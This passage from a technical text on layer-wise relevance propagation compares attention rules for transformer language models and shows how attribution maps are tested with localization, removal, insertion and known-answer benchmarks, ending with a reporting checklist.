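AttnLRP credits the query but loses almost half of the relevance, since 4.5 enters the softmax and only 0.55 leaves it. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defends this loss by comparing it to the share that a bias absorbs. A softmax has a non-zero output even when all its inputs are zero, and that part of the output doesn't come from the scores.

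The rule also has an implied reference point, a score of zero, which means nothing to a softmax. If the scores were 0 and −1.39, the weights would still be 0.8 and 0.2. The softmax step would again pass on 0.55, but all of it would go to the *second* score. This is the arbitrary shift that troubles logits at the output, now inside the network. (If the shift comes from a bias in the keys, the bias absorbs the difference before it reaches the tokens.)

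Conservative propagation and AttnLRP can both run as ordinary backpropagation. For conservative propagation, the programmer marks the fixed quantities as constants and computes gradient × input. Arras and colleagues prove that AttnLRP can similarly be implemented by replacing each product with half of itself plus another half marked as a constant, which halves the gradient without changing the forward pass. Their version ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original software.

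### Positions and other operations

Transformers also encode the order of their tokens. Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers ignore this encoding, which breaks conservation and loses the relevance of structural and positional features. Older models add a position vector to each word's vector, so a map that reports only the word's part leaves out the position's share. Many newer models instead rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Position then affects the output only through the attention weights, so conservative propagation can't assign it any relevance.

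New architectures keep adding operations that need rules, so DynamicLRP, the method in *Always Keep Your Promises*, defines rules for 47 basic tensor operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, instead of for whole layers. These rules covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models for images, text and sound. The rule for addition needs the inputs, but PyTorch doesn't store them because the gradient doesn't need them. DynamicLRP therefore postpones dividing the relevance between those inputs and continues down the graph until it can reconstruct the missing values, then fills in the postponed relevance.

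The paper suggests dividing relevance between the terms of an addition in proportion to their absolute values, a rule Bach and colleagues rejected in their counterexample. The rule for addition matters in transformers because every layer adds its output to its input.

On the image transformer ViT-B/16, DynamicLRP and AttnLRP both scored 1.46 in a removal test, while integrated gradients scored 0.10. DynamicLRP was faster than AttnLRP, processing 9.7 images per second compared with 6.0, but it used about 1.7 times as much memory. In this test, DynamicLRP passed relevance only through the attention values and skipped the softmax, so its equal score isn't evidence for AttnLRP's softmax rule.

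The paper also tested two question-answering models that mark the answer in a given passage. The most relevant token lay inside the marked answer in 97.5% of cases for RoBERTa-large and 98.6% for Flan-T5-large. The test is probably easy, because such a model scores each token as a possible start or end of the answer, and the chain of additions leads from that score directly back to the same token. The paper doesn't report a comparison with plain gradients for this test, which would have shown how easy it is.

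*HiLRP* (2026) reduces attention mechanisms to four classes of operation: linear maps with fixed weights, products of computed quantities, normalizations and gates, and operations that only move activations around. If the rule for each class conserves relevance, any combination of the rules does too. This makes new architectures easier to cover, but as with simpler networks, many relevance maps conserve the same total.

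### One word, two words or a whole answer

At each position in the text, a language model produces one logit for every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens. The simplest starting signal is the logit of the token the model predicts next.

Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and the words contribute to the logits of "are" and "is" as follows:

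| | The | keys | to the | cabinet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | 1 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 7 |
| Logit of "is" | 1 | −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Difference | 0 | 3 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

If the backward pass starts from the logit of "are" alone, "cabinet" is the most relevant word. It completes the noun phrase, so a verb should come next, and this raises the logits of both "are" and "is". Starting from the difference between the two logits removes what they have in common. All the positive relevance for the plural then goes to "keys", and "cabinet" counts as evidence against it.

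The difference start places 7 on "are" and −5 on "is". Starting relevances of 1 and −1 would compare each input word's share of one logit with its share of the other, which would cause the distortions described for image classifiers. Software that runs LRP as a modified gradient starts from 1 and −1, but those values are gradients, which correspond to relevances of 7 and −5.

The rival word also determines what the map explains. Comparing "are" with "were" would highlight words that indicate the present tense. The log-odds of "are" compare it with the whole vocabulary. This avoids choosing a rival but mixes number, tense and meaning in one map.

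Arras and colleagues used the difference between the two verb forms in a test with about 29,000 natural sentences. A good map should give the verb's subject high relevance. The scores below are the share of sentences with the subject among the two most relevant tokens, counting only sentences where the model chose the right verb form.

| | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-3B |
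|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | 0.688 | 0.738 | 0.823 | 0.690 | 0.747 |
| AttnLRP | 0.775 | 0.705 | 0.779 | 0.884 | 0.885 |
| Gradient × input | 0.292 | 0.262 | 0.321 | 0.365 | 0.377 |
| Random relevance | 0.080 | 0.277 | 0.277 | 0.241 | 0.241 |

AttnLRP did better on BERT and Llama, and conservative propagation did better on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, because the architectures share most of their components. For now, a user can't choose between the two rules from the architecture alone.

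The signs of the relevance values were much less informative than their ranking. Arras and colleagues also checked whether the subject had positive relevance and all other tokens had zero or negative relevance. On this measure, both LRP methods did worse than random numbers on every model. A difference start removes support that two words share, but it doesn't make every remaining positive value meaningful.

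Ali and colleagues used the same kind of starting signal, the positive output minus the negative one, to look for bias in a model that classifies film reviews. They ranked people's names by relevance and found no consistent difference between male and female names. The names that pushed the prediction most strongly towards "positive" were mostly common Western male names, such as "lee" and "barry", while those that pushed it most strongly towards "negative" included "saddam hussein", "castro" and "chan". Starting from the positive output alone could have given high relevance to a name that raised both outputs.

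A generated answer has no single logit to start from. The user can compute a separate map for each generated token, starting from that token's logit at the position where the model produced it, or add these maps together. In a text model, each position depends only on the text up to that point, so the user can run the finished text through the model once, place starting values at all answer positions, and get the sum in a single backward pass. The sum doesn't show which generated token each input supported, and tokens with large logits dominate it.

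Earlier parts of the answer also receive relevance. In the answer "Neil Armstrong", most of the relevance for "Armstrong" may go to "Neil", which the model generated. The map for "Armstrong" then shows little about the question's influence. A user who wants to trace the answer to the prompt also needs the map for "Neil".

*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (Allouche and Keshet, 2026) uses one map per generated token in models that answer questions about images or sound. It applies AttnLRP and compares the total relevance of the image or sound tokens with that of the text tokens in the input. The text tokens had more relevance, particularly when the model answered wrongly. The method then adjusts the keys and values at each step so that more relevance falls on the image or sound, while penalizing large changes to the model's predictions.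 On yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs, it raised the accuracy of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 79.8% to 87.9%. The share of image captions that mentioned a non-existent object fell from 52% to 42.7%, though the captions also mentioned fewer of the objects present. Relevance is evidently useful for steering these models, but this is only indirect evidence for the original maps, because the adjustment changes the calculation that they explain.

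### The comparison with leave-one-out

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compares both rules with *leave-one-out*, which masks one token and measures how far the predicted class's logit falls. It uses BERT-base models that classify film reviews. The table shows the average correlation with leave-one-out and a removal score, which compares removing the least relevant tokens first with removing the most relevant first. A higher removal score is better.

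| | Correlation, SST | Correlation, IMDB | Removal, SST | Removal, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| Conservative propagation | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.00 | 0.12 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

On the short SST reviews, conservative propagation matched leave-one-out far better. On the long IMDB reviews, the two rules were almost equal.

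You et al. blame two parts of AttnLRP. One is the rule that splits a product's relevance equally between its two factors, which makes the result depend on the order of multiplication. For x₁x₂x₃ with the values 2, 3 and 4, the output is 24. Computing it as (x₁x₂)x₃ gives relevances of (6, 6, 12), while x₁(x₂x₃) gives (12, 6, 6), even though setting any one input to zero removes all 24. They confirmed the problem in two small attention networks without softmax, which had the same weights but multiplied queries, keys and values in different orders. AttnLRP's maps for the two networks correlated at 0.79 with each other and at 0.07 and −0.07 with leave-one-out.

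The other possible cause is the softmax rule, which relies on the slope at the current scores. Removing a token is a large change, and when attention is spread evenly, the slope may be a poor predictor of the effect of removal.

The head with values 10 and 5 shows how the two quantities come apart. When a token is masked, the softmax gives its weight to the others. Masking the first token lowers the output from 9 to 5, and masking the second raises it from 9 to 10. In general, masking token i lowers the output by

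p_i (v_i − o) / (1 − p_i)

so a token counts in favour only if its value is above the average, o. Conservative propagation gives the second token a relevance of 1, which has the wrong sign. AttnLRP's softmax rule does contain the right comparison. For R(o) = o, it simplifies to

R(s_i) = ½ s_i p_i (v_i − o)

But the factor s_i measures the score relative to zero, while masking a token amounts to setting its score to minus infinity. The second token's score is zero, so its negative effect disappears.

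To locate the error, You and colleagues switched off the softmax rule in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST, switching it off in the last six layers raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching it off in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the rule does the most damage in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results don't fit this as well, because switching the rule off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the best result, 0.30, came from switching it off in roughly the first two thirds of the network.

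Leave-one-out is also a questionable standard. If two words in a review carry the same evidence, removing either one may barely change the prediction, even though removing both would change it. This could be why leave-one-out did much worse than either LRP rule in the IMDB removal test. A low correlation with leave-one-out shows that a map doesn't predict the effect of removing single words, but the map may still rank larger groups of words well. On BERT-base, which rule did better depended on the test. Conservative propagation was closer to leave-one-out, and AttnLRP was better at finding the verb's subject.

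### Relevance for parts of the model

*Activation patching* tests which heads or layers of a model produce a behaviour. It runs the model on one prompt, replaces a component's activation a with its activation a′ from a second prompt, and measures the change in the output. Testing every component this way is slow, so *attribution patching* estimates the change as (a′ − a) times the gradient of the output with respect to a.

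In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) keep this formula but replace the gradient with the relevance per unit of activation, the factor c in R = a · c. They call this *relevance patching*. The second prompt serves as a reference input, so a component with the same activation in both prompts gets no credit.

The test used 100 pairs of prompts such as "Then, Tom and Ann went to the shop. Tom gave a book to", where the model should continue with "Ann". The second prompt in each pair swaps the roles of the two names. The propagated output is the difference between the two names' logits. The table shows how well each estimate correlated with activation patching, with attribution patching listed first and relevance patching second. The *residual stream* is the running vector to which each layer adds its output, and feed-forward layers process each token separately.

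| | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 large | Gemma2-2B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 0.753 → 0.968 | 0.740 → 0.853 | 0.391 → 0.769 | 0.230 → 0.549 |
| Attention outputs | 0.979 → 0.962 | 0.461 → 0.965 | 0.942 → 0.956 | 0.395 → 0.569 |
| Feed-forward outputs | 0.195 → 0.992 | 0.006 → 0.956 | 0.910 → 0.952 | 0.471 → 0.622 |

The improvement is large and almost universal, but agreement was much weaker on Qwen2-7B, the largest model tested. Today's leading models are far larger, so the GPT-2 figures are a poor guide to them.

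Rezaei Jafari and colleagues left the gradient through attention unchanged, so these results are not evidence for or against either attention rule. They changed only the treatment of normalization, activation functions and, in the newer models, gates that multiply two activations. Together with the ablation by Ali and colleagues, this suggests that fixing the normalization matters more than which rule is used for the softmax.

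*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a vector instead of a logit. A language model computes each token's logit by multiplying its final activations by that token's *unembedding vector*. The method passes this vector backwards through the network and obtains an adjusted version, t, at every layer. The relevance of any component is its activation times t, so t is the same kind of factor as c, and starting from the unembedding vector is equivalent to starting from a single logit.

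At each head, the method combines three routes with adjustable weights. By default, 50% goes through the value and 25% each through the query and the key. With these defaults, the method treats attention the same way as AttnLRP, because AttnLRP's two equal splits produce the same percentages and the method borrows its softmax rule. It adds the ability to change the route weights. Giving 50–70% to the values and other content routes worked best for ranking input tokens, while about 20% worked best for ranking heads and neurons. Holding the attention weights fixed corresponds to sending 100% through the value, so whether to hold them fixed may depend on whether the user wants to explain words or components.

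On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the method did better overall than attention-based and gradient-based methods in removal tests on three datasets. Its lead was largest on film reviews, where the evidence is spread over many words. The main comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor conservative propagation, so the improvement may come mostly from what the method shares with AttnLRP. On sentences with two names, its scores for the model's 1,024 heads correlated at 0.80 with those from activation patching, and the two methods shared 14 of their top 20 heads. Conservation was poor, as the small attention example would suggest. The total relevance at the input differed from the target logit by an average of 73% of the logit's size.

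Jantsch and colleagues also describe a drawback of starting from a single logit. Some heads raise the probability of the right name by lowering its competitors' logits, without changing its own. Starting from the right name's logit alone assigns these heads no relevance. Relevance patching uses the difference between the two names' logits, so a head that lowers the rival name's logit does receive relevance.

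## How attribution maps are tested

No method did best overall in the comparisons on transformers. Attribution methods are hard to compare because researchers usually have no correct map to check them against. They can check whether a classifier named the right animal, but nobody knows how much each pixel contributed to the score, and that contribution depends on the output and reference the user chose. Sarpong and Commey cite work by Krishna and colleagues, who applied six attribution methods to the same predictions on four tasks and found that the median rank correlation between the methods' maps was below 0.5.

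Tests therefore use proxies, such as a map's overlap with a labelled object or the change in the output when inputs change. The second kind of test is meant to measure *faithfulness*, or how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that this definition leaves three choices open: which altered inputs to compare with the original, which response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They prove that three common criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

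### Whether relevance falls on the object

The *pointing game*, which Zhang and colleagues used for excitation backprop, measures how often a map's highest point falls on an object of the requested class. Gu and colleagues noticed that always pointing at the centre of the image scores surprisingly well on ImageNet, where most photographs have one large object in the middle.

They therefore made the test harder by keeping only the strongest pixels that together held a chosen percentage of the map's relevance, and counting a hit only if the remaining area lay inside the object's bounding box. Accuracy fell as they kept more relevance. Contrastive LRP did much better than ordinary LRP at every percentage, which suggests that the contrast had removed relevance from backgrounds and other objects. But a map that marked a small cluster in the middle of every picture would still score well.

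The *outside–inside ratio* uses the whole map. In Nam and Lee's version, it is

μ = (average of N(R) outside the object) / (average of N(R) inside it)

where N rescales the map so that its lowest value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. A lower ratio is better. The rescaling keeps the ratio from breaking down when a map has no positive relevance inside the object, but it makes the score depend on extreme values. Suppose every pixel of the object has relevance 1 and the background has 0, so the ratio is 0. If a single background pixel changes to −1, the rest of the background moves to 0.5 after rescaling, and the ratio rises to about 0.5. This may be part of the reason why contrastive LRP scored 0.979 on VGG-16, almost the same as a map with no preference for the object.

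*Segmentation overlap*, the outline score used in the tests of relative attributing propagation, is the area that the thresholded map and the outline share, divided by the area that at least one of them covers. A map that marks only an animal's face can't score above 20% if the face makes up a fifth of the animal. A map that marks the entire picture scores 60% if the object fills 60% of it.

All these tests assume that the evidence lies on the object. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, warn that "A heatmap is not a segmentation mask". They give the example of a handwritten 3, where the empty space on the left is strong evidence that the digit isn't an 8, but an outline of the digit leaves that space out. They also mention a partly hidden bicycle, which a network may recognize from the cyclist. A faithful map would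 lose points in these cases, as with the photographer's tag in the horse pictures. Sarpong and Commey point out the opposite error, in which a map can match the outline perfectly while the network relies on something outside it.

Localization is more informative when a picture contains objects of two classes and the method is tested on each class in turn, because a map that doesn't change with the class can't single out the right object both times.

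### Removing and inserting inputs

Perturbation tests ask the network instead of a human annotator. Samek, Binder and colleagues, whose paper appeared in a journal in 2017, remove regions of an image from the most to the least relevant and record the score f after each step. They summarize the result as the *area over the perturbation curve*:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) · ⟨ Σ_k ( f(x⁽⁰⁾) − f(x⁽ᵏ⁾) ) ⟩

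Here x⁽ᵏ⁾ is the image after k removals, k runs from 0 to L, and the angle brackets mean an average over images. The formula gives the original score minus the average height of the curve, so a larger value means the score falls faster.

In their experiments, they removed 100 regions, or 15.7% of the image, by filling 9×9-pixel squares with random colours. They repeated this ten times to reduce the effect of chance. On 5,040 images from each of three datasets, LRP had a larger area than sensitivity maps or deconvolution, an older backward method. The ε-stabilized rule did slightly better than the αβ-rule with α = 2 and β = 1, though neither was tuned. Sensitivity maps did worse than a random order on one dataset, whose scenes differed from the network's training images.

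In a second experiment, the area tended to grow as a network's accuracy improved during training. A difference in scores between two networks may therefore come from the networks and not from the maps.

The test can also remove the least relevant inputs first, in which case the score should stay high for as long as possible. The hand-worked network shows that the two orders can give conflicting results. For the input (1, 2, 0), the generic step gave the map (7, −2, 0) for class A, and the z⁺-rule gave (3, 2, 0). The table shows the logit of A as zeros replace the inputs one at a time.

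| Map and order | Start | 1 removed | 2 removed | 3 removed | AOPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Most relevant first (higher is better)** | | | | | |
| Generic step: x₁, x₃, x₂ | 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2.75 |
| z⁺-rule: x₁, x₂, x₃ | 5 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3.25 |
| **Least relevant first (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| Generic step: x₂, x₃, x₁ | 5 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0.25 |
| z⁺-rule: x₃, x₂, x₁ | 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 0.75 |

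The z⁺-rule does better in the first order and the generic step does better in the second, because the effect of x₂ depends on whether x₁ is present. While x₁ is present, x₂ lowers the logit by inhibiting h₁. Once x₁ is removed, h₁ is off, and x₂ only supports A through h₂. Each map gives x₂ a single number, so neither can represent both effects.

*Insertion* starts from a blank or blurred image and restores the inputs, most relevant first. If the blank image contains the same values that the removal test uses as replacements, the insertion curve is the curve for removing the least relevant inputs first, in reverse order. A study that reports both insertion and most-relevant-first removal has therefore tested both ends of the ranking. The insertion curve is 0, 7, 7, 5 for the generic step and 0, 7, 5, 5 for the z⁺-rule.

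These tests use only the order of the inputs. *Infidelity*, one of the criteria Shanklin and colleagues compare, also uses the size and sign of the relevances. It averages the squared difference between the change a map predicts and the change that occurs. For maps like these, we can remove one input at a time and compare its relevance with the fall in the logit. The actual falls are 3, −2 and 0. The generic step is wrong by 4 on x₁, and the z⁺-rule is wrong by 4 on x₂, so their infidelity is the same.

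### Where negative relevance goes in the ranking

The generic step scored worse on the first test because the signed ranking put x₂ last. Ranking by absolute value moves x₂ to second place, ahead of x₃, and the two maps then get identical scores in both orders.

Ranking by absolute value suits a test of influence, in which any large change counts, but not a test of support, where it penalizes correct negative relevance, as in the removal tests of the Routing Game. In the pointing game, the point with the highest absolute value may be the strongest evidence *against* the requested class.

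Setting negative values to zero can also create ties. The map (7, −2, 0) becomes (7, 0, 0), and its score is 2.75 or 3.25 depending on which of the tied inputs, x₂ or x₃, the software removes first. Contrastive LRP can leave a large part of an image at exactly zero, and some sorting routines keep tied pixels in their original order, from the top of the image to the bottom. The later part of the curve then gives no information about the map. Breaking ties at random and averaging several runs avoids this.

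A third order first removes the inputs whose attribution values are closest to zero, whatever their sign. *In-Depth Hyperparameter Selection For Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bermúdez Schettino, 2022) traces this order to the first LRP paper. It tests whether supposedly irrelevant inputs have little effect, so it is a fairer test of signed maps than removing the most negative values first.

The thesis compares two ways of assigning LRP rules to the layers of VGG-16, one that combines four rules and one that uses mostly the γ-rule, with γ shrinking towards the output. Bermúdez Schettino concludes that the choice of evaluation measure and the way the heatmap is drawn both have a significant effect, and that users should define their requirements case by case. The main experiments used 50 images of a single class, the axolotl, so a ranking of the rules might not hold for other images.

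### The replacement value is another reference

A network can't process a missing pixel, so every removal test has to replace it with some value. This value is a reference, like the comparison image in DeepLIFT or integrated gradients. In the hand-worked example, DeepLIFT gave the map (0, −1, −8) when the reference was (1, 1, 1). The table compares the two maps with the effect of replacing one input at a time.

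| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map with reference (0, 0, 0) | 7 | −2 | 0 |
| Fall in the logit when 0 replaces the input | 3 | −2 | 0 |
| Map with reference (1, 1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −8 |
| Fall in the logit when 1 replaces the input | 0 | −1 | −8 |

The second map exactly predicts the effect of replacing inputs with 1. It looks useless when tested with zeros, because it assigns the most relevance to x₃, which is already zero. A benchmark that always uses black pixels therefore favours maps with a black reference.

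*IBO* (2024), a paper on testing explanations of tissue images, lists several ways to fill in removed parts of a photograph: black pixels, the dataset's average colour, a blurred copy and colours sampled from the image's histogram. Blurring obscures a feature without fully removing it. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) measured a similar effect by covering more and more segments of an image. Filling each segment with its own average colour hid less from the network than using one colour for all of them, whichever colour that was. The difference grew when the segments were smaller, because smaller segments are more uniform, so their average colour is closer to the original.

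A stronger fill has the opposite drawback. Black squares and random colours produce images unlike the training data, so the score may fall because the picture looks strange. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) demonstrated this by including random masking in a comparison of attribution methods and repeating the test with a different fill. It concluded that the score falls both because information is lost and because isolated pixels look unfamiliar.

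One way to avoid testing a network on unfamiliar images is to remove the most relevant pixels from every image, train a new network on the results and measure its accuracy. But the maps explain the original network, not the new one. If two features carry the same information and the original network used only the first, the new one can learn to use the second and still be accurate when the first is removed.

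Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found another flaw, which they call class information leakage. Suppose the task is to decide whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, and the test blacks it out. The new network can still classify every image correctly from the position of the blacked-out area, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map gets a very poor score.

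They separate the two sources of information with an identity. Write C for the class, M for the *mask* (the record of which pixels the test removed) and x′ for the altered image:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

I(x′; C) is the *mutual information* between the altered image and the class, or how much the image reveals about the class. The first term on the right, which the test should measure, is what the remaining pixels reveal about the class once the mask is known. The second term is what the mask reveals about the class. The third is what the mask adds once the altered image is known.

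With two equally likely sides, the class contains 1 bit of information. The remaining background reveals none of it, and the mask reveals all of it. If the hole is black, the mask can be read from the image, so the last term is zero and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill hides the hole perfectly, the mask would add the full bit, so the total is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, the correct value.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill each missing pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the mask hard to recover. Their method, Remove and Debias (ROAD), needs no retraining and saves up to 99% of the computation. They report that it ranks attribution methods much more consistently across the two removal orders.

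This fill can also give compact maps an advantage. When a map's most relevant pixels are scattered, their neighbours are still there and averaging them nearly restores the picture, but when those pixels form a solid patch, averaging has to fill a large gap and the detail is lost.

*Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) treats the order in which pixels are removed and the fill that replaces them as separate problems. Fills range from an average colour to images generated by diffusion models, and different combinations of order and fill produce conflicting rankings of attribution methods. Testing both removal orders with several fills would show whether a method's lead depends on one combination.

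Another way to make missing regions familiar to the network is to train it from the outset on images with one randomly chosen patch removed. The holes then contain no information about the class, because their positions don't depend on any map. However, the test applies only to networks trained this way.

### Scattered pixels can fool the network

Nam and Lee showed how much the shape of the removed area matters. They took a photograph of a guenon monkey that VGG-16 classified correctly and erased the 4,000 pixels that each method ranked highest, about 8% of the image. Relative attributing propagation and their own method had selected the centre of the monkey's face, and erasing it didn't change the prediction. Erasing the scattered pixels that LRP had selected changed the prediction to "stingray", and erasing 4,000 random pixels changed it to "shower cap".

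A removal test would score the random map higher than the two maps that highlighted the face. Nam and Lee blame deep networks' vulnerability to scattered noise, which resembles an adversarial attack. This is the best explanation for the result with random pixels, but the result for the face is more ambiguous. We can't tell from one photograph whether the test failed to detect important evidence or the network could recognize a guenon from its fur and body without the face.

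The demonstration shows that when a map highlights scattered pixels, a change in the prediction after removing them is weak evidence for the map unless removing random pixels with similar spacing leaves the prediction unchanged. Removing patches instead of single pixels helps because every method then removes areas of the same shape.

A more natural fill doesn't remove the problem entirely. In their 2021 review, Samek and colleagues ran a removal test on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 with simple inpainting, which fills gaps from the surrounding image. Integrated gradients produced by far the steepest drop at first, but the curve then leveled off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, a problem that LRP and occlusion didn't have. A single area under the curve can hide such a pattern, so studies should also show the curves.

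### Scoring the output that the map explains

A removal test also has to track some output, and the result can depend on it as much as on the map. In the sentence "The keys to the cabinet", the earlier example gave "cabinet" the most relevance for the logit of "are" and "keys" the most for the difference between "are" and "is". If the contributions in that example simply add up, removing each map's most relevant word has the following effects:

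| Output the map explains | Word removed | Fall in the logit of "are" | Fall in the lead over "is" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "are" | cabinet | 4 | −1 |
| Difference between "are" and "is" | keys | 2 | 3 |

Each map scores highest when it is tested on the output it explains. When the test uses only the logit of "are", the difference map scores only half as well, even though "keys" is the word that makes the verb plural.

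This mismatch affects published results. Gu and colleagues' patch test tracked only the correct class, so a patch that mostly suppressed a rival class would not have raised the score. The test may therefore understate what the contrast achieved, and this may partly explain guided backpropagation's high score.

Using the probability as the score accounts for the competing classes but introduces saturation. With two classes, a fall in the target logit's lead from 7 to 4 lowers the probability by only 0.017, while a fall from 4 to 1 lowers it by 0.25. When the prediction is confident, the early removals, which matter most in this test, therefore barely change the score. The log-odds also account for the competing classes but don't saturate, which makes them a natural score for maps that start from the log-odds.

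Shanklin and colleagues also hold the class fixed while the input changes. If a test followed whichever class the network currently ranked highest, it would show no loss when the network switched confidently from "guenon" to "stingray".

### Tests with a known answer

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by generating the test images themselves. In the synthetic visual questions of Arras and colleagues, only one object in the picture determined the answer, so the experimenters knew where most of the relevance should fall. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), in *FunnyBirds*, generate pictures of artificial birds and can remove one part at a time, such as the beak. This produces a complete picture of a bird without a beak, with no blacked-out area. Comparing the network's outputs for the two pictures shows how much the part mattered, and the experimenters can check whether the map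 gives it a matching share of the relevance.

For text, Sarpong and Commey recommend a test by Bastings and colleagues that plants a shortcut. The experimenters add particular words to the training data so that these words predict the label, verify that the trained model uses them, and check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. Without this verification, a low rank could mean either that the method missed the shortcut or that the model never learned it.

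Failing such a test is strong evidence against a method, because the map left out something the model demonstrably relied on. Passing is weaker evidence, because a method can find the right input and still produce the same map for every answer. The z⁺-rule found the right object in the synthetic questions, but its map stayed the same when Sixt and Landgraf used it to explain a wrong answer. An experimenter could check for this problem by planting one word for each class and explaining both classes. The word for class A should support A and count against B, which a map that doesn't depend on the class can't show.

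These tests also cover only the kind of evidence that the experimenters planted. A method that finds a single conspicuous word may still fail when evidence is spread over a paragraph or when two features matter only together. The benchmarks that Higgs and colleagues derived from the Lorenz-63 equations were further limited because each was built on one method's definition of relevance.

### What a study should disclose

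With so many possible settings, a score is hard to interpret without knowing which ones were used. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations*, by Duan, Li and colleagues, says that inconsistent configurations have held back comparisons of attribution methods. Their platform, Meta-Rank, runs eight methods on six network architectures and four datasets under shared settings.

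In their 2026 survey, Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items that every attribution study should report. They do not present it as an agreed standard. The right-hand column applies each item to backward methods.

| Item | What to state for a backward method |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and explained output | Logit, probability or difference, and the full starting signal |
| 2. Features and display | Pixels, patches or words; signed, absolute or clipped values; colour scale |
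| 3. Reference | The comparison input, or the zero that the rule implies |
| 4. Meaning of a missing feature | What replaces it |
| 5. Path or sampling scheme | For integrated gradients, the path and number of steps |
| 6. Mathematical properties | Whether the rule conserves relevance, and what biases and stabilizers absorb |
| 7. Approximation and randomness | Number of samples, random seeds and variation between runs |
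| 8. Sanity checks | Whether the map changes when the weights or training labels are random |
| 9. Faithfulness and stability | At least one measure of each |
| 10. Known failures | For example, nearly identical maps for different classes |

The checklist has two gaps for users of LRP. The survey names the conservation rule as one of the five basic choices behind any attribution, but none of the ten checklist items includes the rule used in each layer. Item 9 includes a test result but not the settings that produced it. In one of the survey's own examples, integrated gradients has an insertion score of 0.74 on ResNet-50, but the example doesn't specify the starting image for insertion.

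An LRP study should therefore also list the rule and its parameters for every layer. For each removal or insertion test, it should give the patch size, the number of steps, the order, the fill, the treatment of negative and tied values, and the output tracked. If the researchers tuned any of these, the study should also report whether they used the same images for tuning and for the final score.
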